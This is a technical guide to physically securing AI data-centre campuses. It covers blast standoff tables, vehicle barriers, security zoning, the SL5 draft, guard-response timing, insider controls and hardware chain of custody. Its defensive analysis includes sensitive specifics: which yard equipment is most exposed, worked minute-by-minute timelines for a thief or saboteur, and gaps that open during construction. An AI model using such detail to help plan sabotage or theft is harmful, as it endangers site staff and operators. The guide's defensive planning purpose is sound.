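The US Department of Defense's *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-01, 2018) has tables of planning distances for six charge sizes. One of these, 500 kg, lies between the charges that FEMA associates with a small car (about 230 kg) and a van (about 1,800 kg).

Suppose a data hall has reinforced-concrete outer walls that carry no load from the floors or roof, and the nearest place where a stranger can park is 61 m away. The cube root of 500 is 7.94, so Z is 61 / 7.94, or 7.7.

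For this wall and charge, a standoff of 61 m provides what the Department of Defense calls a low level of protection. The building would not collapse progressively, and deaths would be unlikely, but the damage would be too expensive to be worth repairing and the space around it would be unusable. This is a poor result for a hall full of racks, though it may be tolerable for an office whose staff survive.

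At 129 m (Z = 16), the same wall gives medium protection, with minor damage that is worth repairing. At 280 m (Z = 35), the building could go back into use immediately. At 27 m (Z = 3.4), it would be on the point of collapse. An operator therefore has to choose how much damage to accept as well as what size of charge to plan for.

The cube-root rule is unsafe for scaling distances between charge sizes in these tables. For low protection, the rule gives 97 m for a 2,000 kg charge, 1.6 times the distance for 500 kg, whereas the Department of Defense gives 202 m. The rule keeps the peak pressure the same, but the pressure from a larger charge lasts longer, which does more damage to a heavy wall. Designers should read the distance for their own charge from the tables, and the standards forbid extrapolating beyond them.

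### What the American guidance asks for

The military standards were a response to the 1996 lorry bombing of Khobar Towers, a housing complex in Saudi Arabia, which killed 19 American airmen. An official inquiry found that the Department of Defense had no standards for protecting its permanent buildings, and the department issued its first in 1999. FEMA reproduces a model of the attack in which moving the bomb from 24 m to 122 m away greatly reduces the damage.

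Earlier editions set distances from buildings to parking, roads and controlled perimeters. The 2018 revision removed those distances and the assumed threat they were based on, according to a briefing by NAVFAC Far East (2024), part of the US Navy's construction command. *About the UFC Program*, a page on WBDG, the website that publishes the criteria, still lists the version with changes from May 2024.

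The remaining minimum requires a new building to stand at least 6 m inside the installation's perimeter if there are 9 m or more of clear ground outside the perimeter. If there is less clear ground, the building must stand further in so that the two distances total 15 m. These distances offer some protection against a bomb aimed at a neighbouring building, but they are not meant to protect against a charge of a chosen size aimed at the building itself.

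They also protect people rather than equipment. The Department of Defense applies them to buildings that routinely hold at least 11 of its personnel, at a density above one person per 40 square metres. A data hall of 10,000 square metres would need more than 250 people to reach that density, so most halls would be exempt even on a military base. A private operator that advertised compliance with the minimum would therefore be promising little protection.

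The planning tables are more useful to an AI site. When the designer has identified a specific explosive threat, they give the distance at which ordinary construction is adequate without a special blast analysis. The distances below are for 500 kg of explosive and non-load-bearing walls.

| Wall | Very low protection: onset of collapse | Low: not worth repairing | Medium: repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
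| Metal panels on a steel frame | 105 m | 140 m | 345 m |
| Concrete block without reinforcement | 49 m | 148 m | 276 m |
| Metal studs with brick facing | 72 m | 91 m | 164 m |
| Reinforced concrete | 27 m | 61 m | 129 m |
| Reinforced masonry | 24 m | 37 m | 83 m |

Changing the walls from metal panels to reinforced concrete reduces the standoff distance needed for medium protection by 216 m. Many large sheds have metal-panel walls because they are cheap and quick to build, so an operator that puts racks in one may need far more land than it expects. Load-bearing walls usually need more distance too. One made of reinforced concrete needs 280 m for medium protection because the standards allow it less damage.

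Reinforced masonry does better than concrete in the table partly because of the assumed dimensions. The masonry is 20 to 30 cm thick and spans at most 4.3 m, while the concrete may be only 15 cm thick and span up to 6 m. The table does not cover data-hall walls with taller spans. The Department of Defense allows these figures only for early planning, and a blast engineer should check the final design.

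FEMA's manual has no single required distance. Its method is to choose a charge, find the closest point that a vehicle can reach on each side, estimate the pressure and compare it with known damage. FEMA gives these approximate ranges, here converted from pounds per square inch:

| Pressure in the open | Typical damage |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 kPa | Window glass breaks |
| 8–12 kPa | Sheet-metal panels buckle |
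| 12–20 kPa | Concrete-block walls fail |
| 28–48 kPa | Serious damage to steel-framed buildings |
| 41–62 kPa | Severe damage to reinforced concrete |

Choosing which explosive charge to design for is the weakest step in setting a standoff distance, because FEMA calls predicting a terrorist's bomb "tenuous at best". The second edition, the Department of Homeland Security's *Reference Manual to Mitigate Potential Terrorist Attacks Against Buildings* (2011), leaves that choice to owners, and its advice is not mandatory.

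### Stopping a moving vehicle

The Department of Defense distinguishes drivers who want to avoid attention from those willing to break through. Drivers who want to avoid attention leave the vehicle where it looks ordinary. Parking bans, kerbs and patrols can keep them at a distance, so the department does not require crash-resistant barriers unless a threat analysis justifies them. Only a barrier that can absorb the vehicle's energy will keep a driver who is willing to break through at the standoff distance.

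A vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. A 6.8-tonne lorry carries about 0.6 megajoules at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) and nearly three times as much, 1.7 megajoules, at 50 miles per hour (80 km/h). Slowing vehicles down can therefore be cheaper than buying a stronger barrier.

ASTM F2656, an American crash-test standard, rates barriers by test vehicle, speed and penetration. In the rating M50-P1, M means a medium lorry of 6.8 tonnes and 50 is its speed in miles per hour. P1 means that the front of the lorry's load bed, where a bomb would probably be, travelled no more than 1 m past the barrier. P2 allows up to 7 m and P3 up to 30 m.

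Part 1 of ISO 22343, the international standard, gives a test method, and Part 2 gives guidance on using barriers. Its ratings include the vehicle's type, mass and speed, the angle of impact and the measured penetration. The two standards measure penetration from different faces of the barrier, so a buyer should check the test report before comparing products.

Designers should add the distance a vehicle may penetrate past the barrier to the standoff. If a hall needs 129 m and the barrier has a P2 rating, which allows up to 7 m of penetration, the barrier should be 136 m away. The rating covers only the tested conditions, including the foundation, so a bollard in shallow or soft ground may perform worse. A 29.5-tonne heavy goods vehicle, another ASTM test class, has more than four times the energy of the medium lorry at the same speed. AI campuses receive such vehicles throughout construction,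 so guards may not find one suspicious.

A bend in the approach road can reduce impact energy by limiting a vehicle's speed, whereas a long straight road pointing at the gate gives the driver room to accelerate. On a flat bend, the highest speed is roughly the square root of the product of the tyre grip coefficient, gravitational acceleration and the bend's radius. With a grip coefficient of 0.7 and a radius of 20 m, that is about 42 km/h. At that speed, the medium lorry has little more than a quarter of the energy it has at 80 km/h. This works only if the driver cannot cut the corner, so the verge needs a ditch, bank or row of bollards.

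Fixed barriers can protect the rest of the perimeter, but the gate needs one that opens, such as a rising wedge or a sliding beam. Two barriers in sequence, with only one open at a time, stop a second vehicle from following the first through. Staff must be able to open them by hand, because fire engines may arrive during a power failure.

The yard where guards inspect vehicles should be a full standoff distance from the halls and from important outdoor equipment, with enough room for waiting lorries. For a parked bomb, the Department of Defense measures standoff from the place where guards check identification to the nearest part of the building. A checkpoint beside the loading dock gives no protection against a lorry that explodes during the check. Site staff can carry smaller goods from the inspection yard to the building in vehicles that never leave the campus.

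The department wants loading docks on the outer edge of a building, as far as possible from crowded areas and critical infrastructure. On an AI site, that means keeping them away from the main switchgear and cooling pumps as well as the offices. Lorries carrying full racks still have to come up to the hall because of the racks' weight, so guards should inspect them at the yard before letting them in.

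For parking, the department likewise measures standoff from the nearest edge of the car park or its driving lanes, and it advises against parking under or on top of a building. It usually applies the same distances to official vehicles, since someone could tamper with them while they are away from the site. An AI operator should also apply them to contractors' vans, which may otherwise park beside the generators for convenience.

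### Measuring to the equipment outside

The military standards cover outdoor equipment mainly as a possible hiding place for a device. They require a strip up to 10 m wide around a building, in which nobody could conceal a device the size of a 15 cm cube. Equipment is allowed in the strip if passers-by can see around it or if it has a locked enclosure. The planning tables give distances for walls, roofs and windows, but none for transformers or chillers.

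This leaves out much of what an AI campus needs to protect. Suppose the hall in the example stands 129 m from a public road, with chillers and transformers in a 40 m strip on the road side. The nearest of them is then 89 m from the road. A 500 kg charge produces about 8 kPa in the open at roughly 126 m, which is enough to buckle sheet metal on FEMA's scale, and the pressure at 89 m is higher. The concrete hall might need only minor repairs, but its racks could stop because of crumpled fan housings or broken pipes.

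That calculation is only a warning sign. A chiller's steel frame may survive when its casing buckles, and a transformer's heavy tank is stronger than its porcelain insulators. The designer needs information from the manufacturer or a blast engineer. The designer should also measure standoff to every item whose loss would stop the site.

A better layout is often the cheapest remedy. Car parks, storm-water ponds and stores of low-value goods can go nearest the road. Chillers can go behind the hall or between two halls, if they have enough open air to shed heat and do not draw in each other's exhaust. If no other public road runs behind the example hall, moving the 40 m strip to the far side would put it well over 129 m from the road without buying any land.

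Substations are harder to move. The incoming power line limits where they can go, and the utility may own the equipment and control the fence. An operator should settle the substation's position and protection before signing the connection agreement. Two feeds are much less useful as a backup if their transformers stand side by side next to the same road.

Fuel creates a fire risk as well as a blast risk. Running 100 megawatts on diesel generators for a day takes about 600,000 litres, at roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. The Department of Defense bases the distance between tanks and buildings on the fuel's flammability, not on an explosive equivalent, and refers designers to the American fire code NFPA 30. The tanks also need walls or drainage to keep burning fuel away from the generators and transformers.

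### When land is short

Standoff quickly becomes expensive because it requires more land and fencing. A hall measuring 200 by 100 m needs a site of about 7 hectares to have 61 m of clear ground on every side. Increasing the distance to 129 m takes the site to more than 16 hectares and the fence from about 1,090 to 1,630 m. FEMA shows that strengthening a building costs less as standoff increases, but warns that its curve omits the cost of the extra land and perimeter. The cheapest distance therefore lies between a heavily strengthened building beside the road and an ordinary building on a very large site.

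Stronger walls can replace only some of the standoff distance. The Department of Defense recommends a minimum Z of 1.19 for new buildings, however strong they are. For a 500 kg charge, it rounds the resulting distance up to 10 m. The figures in *MIL-HDBK-1013/14* imply that the same charge would completely destroy an ordinary building at 19 m. Walls, doors and supports at the minimum distance therefore need heavy strengthening. Large cooling vents make this harder because they let the blast through even a strong wall.

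A solid wall or earth bank can stop fragments and weaken the blast close behind it. The blast wave passes over the top and re-forms further back, so a wall or bank at the fence may do little for a hall 60 m away. A poorly built wall can also break into flying debris. Walls and banks make most sense close to small, important items such as a transformer or a pump station.

The last option is to plan for a smaller charge. This is reasonable if something prevents the larger one from arriving, such as an inspection yard or a height limit that excludes lorries. If designers assume a smaller charge only to fit the building onto the plot, the risk from the larger one remains. The Department of Defense allows designers to use a controlled perimeter to justify a smaller charge. In its tables, the example hall needs 129 m of standoff from a 500 kg charge but only 32 m from a 100 kg charge for the same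 medium protection. A campus could therefore keep uninspected vehicles beyond 129 m and let inspected vans use a road 32 m from the hall.

### Aircraft, observers and rifles

A drone can explode against the roof or the cooling equipment, where the standoff is zero. Moving the fence out by 100 m adds only a few seconds to a fast drone's flight, far less than the warning time a sensor needs to provide. Spacing out the equipment is more useful, although the roof still needs separate protection. One hit is less likely to disable two sets of cooling equipment on opposite sides of a hall than two in the same yard.

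Distance can keep someone on a public road from seeing guard routines, camera positions or the labels on equipment. NPSA advises making such reconnaissance both less informative and more likely to be noticed. Open ground makes it easier to notice, because a person who crosses it to get a better view is easy to see. Distance cannot hide a campus from satellites, as the Iranian video of Stargate UAE showed.

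The attack on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, shows how little a fence protects equipment from gunfire. On 16 April 2013, attackers cut nearby telephone cables and then fired rifles at the substation from outside its fence. They damaged 17 large transformers, which leaked cooling oil and overheated. The attack caused more than $15 million in damage, and repairs took nearly a month. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity.

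A regional grid can send power along other lines, but an AI campus with one substation may have no alternative, and a new large transformer can take two years or more to arrive. American regulators responded to the Metcalf attack with CIP-014, a rule that requires owners of the most critical transmission substations to assess threats and prepare security plans. The rule may well not cover a data centre's own transformers.

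Rifles are effective over several hundred metres, so a fence placed 129 m away for blast protection leaves transformers within range. Extra distance makes accurate fire harder and gives guards a better chance of noticing the shooter, but blocking the line of sight usually works better and takes less land. The Department of Defense recommends walls, privacy fencing or planting to shield building entrances from outside vantage points. The same approach works for a transformer, although an ordinary opaque screen does not stop bullets. For the few items that would take longest to replace, a bullet-resistant wall may be worth the extra cost.

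The screen is better placed beside the equipment than on the outer fence, because guards can then still see through the fence to the ground beyond, and the screen can be shorter. It must leave room for cooling air and maintenance, and cameras should cover the space behind it so that an intruder cannot hide there. Metcalf is also a reason to take the cheap precaution of giving the alarms a second communications route, well away from the first, so that they still get through if one set of cables is cut.

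## Dividing the site into security zones, from fence to rack

Standoff distance limits what an attacker can do from outside. Once someone gets over the fence or comes through the gate with a valid pass, the site depends on the boundaries between that person and the hardware.

In a nested layout, the inner boundaries are usually the strongest. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's *KSK Physical Security Policy* applies this order to the equipment that signs the top level of the internet's domain-name system. It requires at least four tiers of protection around the critical parts unless two trusted people are watching them, and each tier must be harder to force than the one outside it. The same order makes financial sense for a data centre because the inner boundaries are shorter. The fence around a hall may be more than 1,600 m long and the mesh around a group of racks only 50 m, so the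 same budget buys a stronger barrier near the racks.

Zoning reduces risk but cannot remove it, as the RCMP's *GCPSG-015* (2024), a Canadian government guide to the subject, warns.

### From the boundary to the rack

The table gives a workable layout for a large AI campus. It follows common practice, but the details are a judgement about this kind of site and do not come from any one standard.

| Zone | Purpose | Who may enter | Barrier | Sensor | Check on what leaves |
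|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary (land outside the fence) | Notice people who approach or study the site | Anyone with a reason to be there | Signs, ditches, vehicle barriers | Cameras, patrols | None |
| Fence and gates | Raise the first alarm; turn away people with no business on site | Staff, contractors, expected deliveries | Fence and gates | Vibration sensors, with cameras to confirm an alarm | Vehicle search; hardware needs a release order |
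| Yard | Protect power, cooling and fuel equipment | Maintenance crews, guards, escorted drivers | Locked enclosures around the equipment | Motion detectors, door contacts | Parts and tools against the job sheet |
| Building | Separate offices and loading dock from technical rooms | Staff, registered visitors | Walls, roof, strong doors, grilles on vents | Door and roof sensors | Goods leave only through the dock |
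| Data hall | Keep out everyone without work to do there | Technicians with a current job, escorted visitors | Full-height walls, entry vestibule | Motion detectors, door contacts | Search for drives and components |
| Cage | Separate one customer or project from another | Technicians for those racks | Steel mesh | Door contacts, camera on the aisle | Two people sign for hardware |
| Rack | Protect trays, cables and ports | The technician named on the work order | Locked doors | Lock log; alarm when a tray drops off the network | Serial number against the work order |

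A fence delays a person with tools for only a short time, so its main value is the early alarm. Some data centres have no fence, and Part 6 of the international data-centre standard ISO/IEC 22237 (ISO/IEC, 2024) has separate provisions for premises with and without external barriers. A data hall in a city office block doesn't have the extra minutes of delay that a fence and yard would provide, so it needs stronger inner walls or a faster guard response.

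People and goods should leave by different doors, so that guards would easily notice anyone carrying a compute tray through the staff exit. Storage drives are harder to spot because a small one fits in a pocket, so searches of people leaving the hall should concentrate on drives.

A cage is most useful where several customers share a hall, or where a company keeps its most sensitive work apart from the rest. The mesh has to run from the ceiling down through any raised floor. In a hall with one owner and one kind of work, a cage may delay an intruder too little to justify its cost.

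### Protection classes and Red Zones

ISO/IEC 22237 grew out of a European series, EN 50600. Designers who use it give each room and cable route a separate protection class for each hazard. TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 22237 Data Center Standard*, a guide from a German certification company, lists four classes each for unauthorised access, intrusion, internal fires and other internal hazards such as overheating, and three for external hazards such as floods. The building as a whole has no class, according to CENELEC's *prEN 50600-1* (2026), the draft of a new European edition. An operator that advertises a "Protection Class 4 data centre" is therefore misusing the term.

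To protect against unauthorised access, a site must use at least three of the classes. Rooms for electrical and mechanical equipment belong in Class 3. The 2014 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50600-2-5* (2016) explains that computer rooms need at least the same class because the power and cooling equipment exists to serve them. This reasoning concerns only keeping the computers running. The draft leaves the secrecy of data to the owner's risk analysis, which may call for extra access controls on the racks.

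*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from secrecy instead. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. The draft, version 0.1, comes from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It assumes an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

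Under SL5, every system with a network path to protected information, such as the weights of the most capable models, must be in a Red Zone. Black Zones have no such path, and one building may contain both kinds of zone. Within the Red Zones, the machines that work directly with those models form smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves.

Red Zones follow the construction rules for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings in which the US government keeps secret intelligence material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous enclosure, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. There must be no gaps around pipes and ducts that pass through it. Soundproofing prevents eavesdropping, radio shielding keeps electronic emissions inside, and power conditioning stops spies from using fluctuations in a machine's power supply to work out what it is doing. Sensors cover every entrance and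 detect movement inside.

Racks that process the protected models in a Weight Enclave also need their own shielded enclosures. These must reduce emissions by 100 decibels between 1 kHz and 10 GHz, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. This will be awkward to achieve with AI hardware because the enclosure must let in air, coolant pipes and data cables without leaking radio signals, and a GB300 rack needs plenty of airflow to remove the roughly 13.5 kW of heat it releases into the air. Thiergart and colleagues list the necessary level of shielding as an open question.

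*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that, outside classified work, current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions. SL5 therefore adds a protection that an operator following an ordinary standard would probably lack.

| | ISO/IEC 22237 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the zones | Each room's function and the owner's risk analysis | Network access to protected information |
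| Levels | Up to four classes for each hazard | Red or Black |
| Power and cooling rooms | Class 3 for access | Black, if they have no network path to protected information |
| Response to intruders | Barriers should outlast the time needed to stop the intruder | Alarm response within 5 or 15 minutes |
| Who confirms compliance | Certification companies, each with its own criteria | The operator's own security chief or site security manager |

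Both systems leave room for generous self-assessment. TÜV NORD says ISO/IEC 22237 has no official evaluation scheme, so certifiers interpret the standard themselves and their certificates are hard to compare. TÜV NORD has a reason to stress this problem, because it sells its own criteria as the remedy. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether an operator's certification of its own site provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

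The SCIF rules may also have changed. The draft relies on version 1.5 of the *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The Security Industry Association (2026) reports that the underlying directive, ICD 705, was modernised in January 2025. A designer should check the current text before building to version 1.5.

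### How far SL5 covers sabotage and hardware theft

SL5 names availability as an objective alongside secrecy and integrity, so sabotage is within its scope. But its list of critical assets includes only models, research, software and data. Which SCIF rules apply depends on whether the operator chooses to plan only for the theft of weights and encryption keys or also for sabotage. The draft sets no blast distance and no barrier for outdoor cooling equipment. It also leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression shared between Red Zones.

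Theft of hardware gets less attention than theft of model weights. The doors and searches that stop a spy from carrying out weights on a drive would also hinder a thief stealing a tray of accelerators. Accelerators in Weight Enclaves must resist tampering, possibly by erasing the secrets they hold, which protects the model if the chips are stolen. But a box of unused accelerators contains no weights and has no network path to any, so under the SL5 definitions a storeroom can be in a Black Zone even if it holds $8 million of spare trays. The cooling pumps can be in a Black Zone too.

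An operator could draw two maps, one showing where protected information is and the other showing which equipment would be expensive or slow to replace. Each room should then get the stricter of the two levels of protection indicated by the maps.

### Whether the guards arrive in time

CENELEC's draft recommends, but does not require for compliance, that the delay remaining after the first detection exceed the time it takes to stop the intruder. It says that the delays of successive barriers add up. The draft gives no delays in minutes, so the designer has to obtain them from tests or estimate them.

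A 15-minute response time has to include checking the alarm, calling for help, travelling to the site, getting through its doors and finding the intruder.

The times below are assumptions for an example site. The clock starts when someone attacks the fence and its sensor raises the alarm.

| Step | Minutes for the step | Minutes since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 1 | 1 |
| Cross the yard | 1 | 2 |
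| Force the building door | 4 | 6 |
| Force the hall door | 3 | 9 |
| Get into the cage | 2 | 11 |
| Open the rack | 1 | 12 |
| Remove two trays | 4 | 16 |
| Carry them out past the fence | 3 | 19 |

A thief needs 19 minutes to get the trays off the site, so guards with a 15-minute response time arrive four minutes before he can leave. A saboteur needs only 12 minutes to reach the inside of a rack, so they arrive three minutes too late to stop him. He may also be able to damage the rack without opening it, which would give him even more time before they arrive.

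The cooling pumps are less well protected than the trays. If their enclosure in the yard holds for two minutes, a saboteur reaches them four minutes after the alarm, 11 minutes before the guards arrive. An attack on the pumps would therefore stop the racks, even though the site protects its trays against theft.

These results also depend on where the first alarm comes from. If the fence sensor misses the thief and the first alarm comes when he starts to force the building door, he still needs 17 minutes, and the guards arrive two minutes before he finishes. If the first alarm comes when he starts on the hall door, he needs only 13 minutes and gets away. Better sensors inside the hall would not change that outcome, because by then too little of the route remains to delay him until the guards arrive.

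Delays and response times vary, so a positive margin does not guarantee that the guards arrive in time. Suppose the thief's time and the guards' time are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of three minutes. The four-minute margin against the thief then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 minutes, and the guards arrive in time about 83% of the time. Against the saboteur in the hall, where the margin is minus three minutes, they do so about 24% of the time. An operator that wants to stop nearly every thief needs a margin well above four minutes.

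If the owner installs a hall door that holds for eight minutes instead of three, the saboteur reaches the inside of the rack after 17 minutes, two minutes after the guards arrive. The new door does not delay an attack on the pumps. Their enclosure would have to hold for more than 13 minutes, which is hard to achieve if it also has to let in air and maintenance crews.

A faster guard response helps everywhere. If a team on site can reach any point in three minutes, it arrives one minute before the saboteur gets to the pumps and nine minutes before he gets into a rack. The team also has to be strong enough to stop the attack, and two unarmed guards may not be able to stop three people with power tools.

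SL5 takes its two response times from the SCIF rules. Guards must respond within 5 minutes where secret material is accessible outside containers, and within 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. Staff cannot lock a running rack in a container, so the 5-minute limit seems the closer fit for data halls, although the draft does not assign either limit to them. Even if guards responded in 5 minutes, they would reach the pumps in the example one minute too late. Sites under the US export rule have a separate guard and response requirement.

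### People with valid passes

An employee with a valid pass gets through the doors in seconds without setting off an alarm, so the timing rule offers little protection. The site also needs a way to detect when an authorised person does something unauthorised.

SL5 sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff at the second-highest level and suppliers' technicians, must be escorted continuously by someone at the highest level, and what they do must be logged. New Zealand's communications intelligence agency, the GCSB, calls an area with a two-person rule a no-lone zone, where at least one other person witnesses every action.

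The second person has to understand the work. A guard who cannot tell a storage drive from a power module cannot properly check a repair. The two people must also not be colluding. If one employee in 200 were willing to steal, random pairing would put two of them together about once in 40,000 pairs. The real risk would be much higher if friends chose their own shifts or the same criminal recruited both people. SL5 includes advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating the people who authorise sensitive operations together. Rotating the pairs who enter the hall would also make collusion harder.

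Background checks reduce the number of people who might abuse their access. SL5 calls for fresh checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, with interviews of the employee and references for the top two levels. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough against the best state intelligence services. They also list as an open question whether companies can monitor staff under strict privacy laws, such as those in California and Illinois.

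An entry vestibule, or mantrap, is a small space between two interlocking doors. The second opens only after the first has closed and the system has identified the person inside, so nobody can follow a colleague through. SL5 requires these vestibules at every entry and exit of a Red Zone, with more than one form of identification and sensors to detect a second person. If each passage takes 20 seconds, one vestibule handles 180 people an hour. A large site needs several for shift changes, and more space if guards also search people on the way out.

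In a fire, everyone must be able to get out immediately, and the usual exit checks stop working. An assembly point inside the fence lets staff escape the building without leaving the site. Guards can watch the emergency exits, and staff can check the hardware before normal work resumes.

#### Matching serial numbers to live hardware

Unlike a list of the serial numbers the company bought, a live inventory shows which devices are responding on the network and in which slots. If a tray in rack 14 stops responding and no work order covers that rack, the control room can send someone to check within minutes instead of finding a gap at the next annual count.

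The comparison is also useful at the loading dock. Staff scan each serial number before a tray leaves, and the live inventory should show that tray as disconnected. If a device with the same serial number is still running in the hall, the label is wrong and the tray should not leave.

Labels are easier to fake than the built-in identities that SL5 calls for in accelerators. Each chip would hold a secret key from the factory and use it to prove its identity to other systems, a process called attestation. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* suggests linking this proof to tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that an outsider could verify what is in a data centre and who has touched it.

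Boxed spares and failed trays cannot be detected over a network, so people still have to count them and check the seals. A power cut also takes hundreds of trays offline at once. When power returns, staff should compare the inventory with the one from before the cut and account for every missing tray.

SL5's ban on microphones and cameras in Red Zones may complicate Aarne's idea. The ban concerns equipment for meetings, but it is unclear whether it also covers fixed security cameras. An operator needs to settle this before relying on video from inside the hall.

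### Locked racks and frequent repairs

Locks and witnesses slow down repairs. A site of 740 GB300 racks has 13,320 compute trays. Assuming each tray needs a technician once every two years on average, staff would make about 18 visits a day. At 90 minutes each, with two authorised people present, the visits would take about 55 hours of staff time a day, or seven eight-hour shifts. A supplier's technician who needs an escort would add a third person.

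Under this pressure, staff may start leaving a row of racks unlocked or sharing one key. In a hardware manual, Oracle advises owners to keep rack keys in a secure place, store spare parts in a locked cabinet, and periodically check the racks for tampered locks and doors left unlocked by accident.

Electronic locks suit racks better than a shared key because the maintenance system can open one rack for one named technician during a set period, then raise an alarm if the door stays open. The locks need a mechanical override for power failures, and guards should keep the override key under seal.

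Grouping repairs means people enter the hall less often, but failed chips sit idle for longer. At October's rental price, the site loses about $644 a day for each failed tray of four GPUs, assuming the rest of the rack keeps working. If technicians repair everything in one weekly round, a failed tray waits three and a half days on average, and the site loses about $15 million a year. With a daily round, the average wait is half a day and the annual loss is about $2.1 million.

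In this example, a daily round is a reasonable compromise. The racks stay locked outside a known period, and witnesses can be present without being on call all night. Some failures, such as a coolant leak, will still need an immediate visit. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing a security incident. The operator should therefore agree in advance who may shut down racks and who may open them.

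### Construction beside running halls

A large campus often opens one hall while builders work on the next. CENELEC's design process calls for acceptance testing of the whole data centre before it goes into service, but on a phased site the first hall may run for months before the final fence, sensors and access system are complete.

Construction weakens the protection. Hundreds of workers may hold valid gate passes, cutting tools are already on site, and dust and vibration set off alarms. New pipes and cables also need holes through finished walls, which stay open until someone seals them.

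Suppose only a light temporary partition, which holds for one minute, separates the running hall in the earlier example from a building site. A thief with a contractor's pass is already inside the fence, so the first alarm comes from a sensor on the partition. He is inside a rack after four minutes and off the site with two trays after 11, before the guards arrive at 15. The site has lost its protection against theft, even though the fence and the hall door have not changed.

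A partition that takes eight minutes to break through would raise the thief's total time to 18 minutes and put the guards three minutes ahead of the thief again. The partition needs its own alarm, which builders must not switch off without the guards' agreement. The running hall also needs its full set of doors, sensors and searches before the first accelerators arrive, even if the offices and the rest of the campus are unfinished.

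The building site should be a separate zone with its own gate, car park, lifts and toilets, so that builders never need to cross the operating area. Their passes should expire when their job ends. When builders have to enter the running hall, for example to connect a coolant pipe, they count as visitors and need an escort. Afterwards, someone other than the installer should inspect the new opening from both sides.

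IAPS warns that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Fast construction makes this hard to correct, because operators cannot quickly add Red Zone walls and shielding once a hall is finished and its racks are running. The SL5 task force therefore published the requirements with long lead times first.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes the strictest recent design, which gives up much of the flexibility that makes these controls hard to apply. Its purpose-built SL5 facilities would be used for inference (running trained models) and would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access.

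Inside, the design splits the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. The engineers use mathematical proofs to check that the rules for exchanging data work as specified. They also leave out every feature the facility does not need, so there is less for an attacker to exploit and for the designers to check.

Fixed software suits a facility that runs one approved model for months, but it would be a poor fit for a research cluster, where researchers change their code every day. RAND accepts that these constraints limit the design's general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators could build such facilities now with proven technology.

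Restricting entry gives insiders fewer chances to steal or damage hardware, although the design's stated aims are to keep models, algorithms and data secret and intact. The entry restrictions do not protect pumps and transformers outside the building from sabotage.

Hardware would still fail. If trays fail at random, at the assumed average of one failure per tray every two years, about 22% would be out of service after six months without a repair visit, and the average over the six months would be nearly 12%. An operator that wants very few people in the hall therefore has to either buy spare capacity and leave failed machines in place, or design the racks so that a robot can replace the trays.

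## Guarding chips in shipment, storage, repair and disposal

Security zones protect hardware only while it is on site. Before it arrives, a rack passes through factories, lorries, aircraft and warehouses that other companies run, and its trays later leave for repair, resale or scrap. To track the hardware, the operator needs a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held each item, when they passed it on and in what condition.

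### One rack from factory to scrap

The table follows a GB300 rack from an overseas factory to an American site. It is based on common practice and some judgement rather than any one standard.

| Change of custody | Record | Protection | Check at the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory to haulier | Serial numbers of the rack, trays and GPUs, tied to a crate number | Plain crate with numbered seals and shock indicators | Driver, vehicle and collection code match the booking |
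| Haulier to airline | Export declaration and air waybill | Locked cage at the airport | Seal numbers; goods, licence and recipient agree |
| Airline to warehouse | Customs release and warehouse receipt | Alarmed warehouse with cameras | Seal numbers and weight |
| Warehouse to lorry | Release order from the owner | Locked hard-sided trailer, two trackers | Call to the haulier on a number already on file |
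| Lorry to operator | Delivery receipt | Inspection yard, then a locked storeroom | Staff open the crate, scan every tray and later switch it on |
| Storeroom to hall | Work order | Locked rack and live inventory | Serial number matches the slot |
| Hall to repairer | Return authorisation | Sealed box, with the drives removed | Serial numbers of the tray sent and the tray received |
| Operator to buyer or recycler | Bill of sale or destruction certificate | Sealed transport | Buyer's identity, or a witness at the shredder |

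The factory should send the operator a list of the serial numbers separately from the shipping papers, so that someone who alters the papers in transit cannot also alter the list.

A seal shows that someone has opened a crate, but it hardly delays a thief. The receiver should therefore compare the seal's number with the one the sender supplied directly, and photograph the seal before cutting it.

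Weighing a crate detects missing goods but not substitutes of the same weight. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a stolen trailer carrying about nine tonnes of sand, as much as five crated GB300 racks weigh. The thieves left the sand behind. Because the trailer carried Nvidia's branding, the theft is also a reason to keep chipmakers' names off trailers and crates.

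The operator can't confirm what it has received until the rack is running and each GPU has passed an identity check. If the hardware sits in a storeroom for three months before anyone switches it on, a substitution could go unnoticed for that long, and every company that handled the crate could plausibly blame another. Testing a sample of trays on arrival would shorten this delay.

### Standards for warehouses and lorries

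The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry group of manufacturers and freight companies, publishes the best-known security standards for valuable cargo. Its Facility Security Requirements for warehouses cover fences, dock doors, cameras, alarms, staff vetting and locked cages for high-value goods, and have three levels, from A (the strictest) to C. Its Trucking Security Requirements cover trailer locks, tracking, driver training, routes and stops, with levels from 1 (the strictest) to 3. A separate standard covers secure lorry parks.

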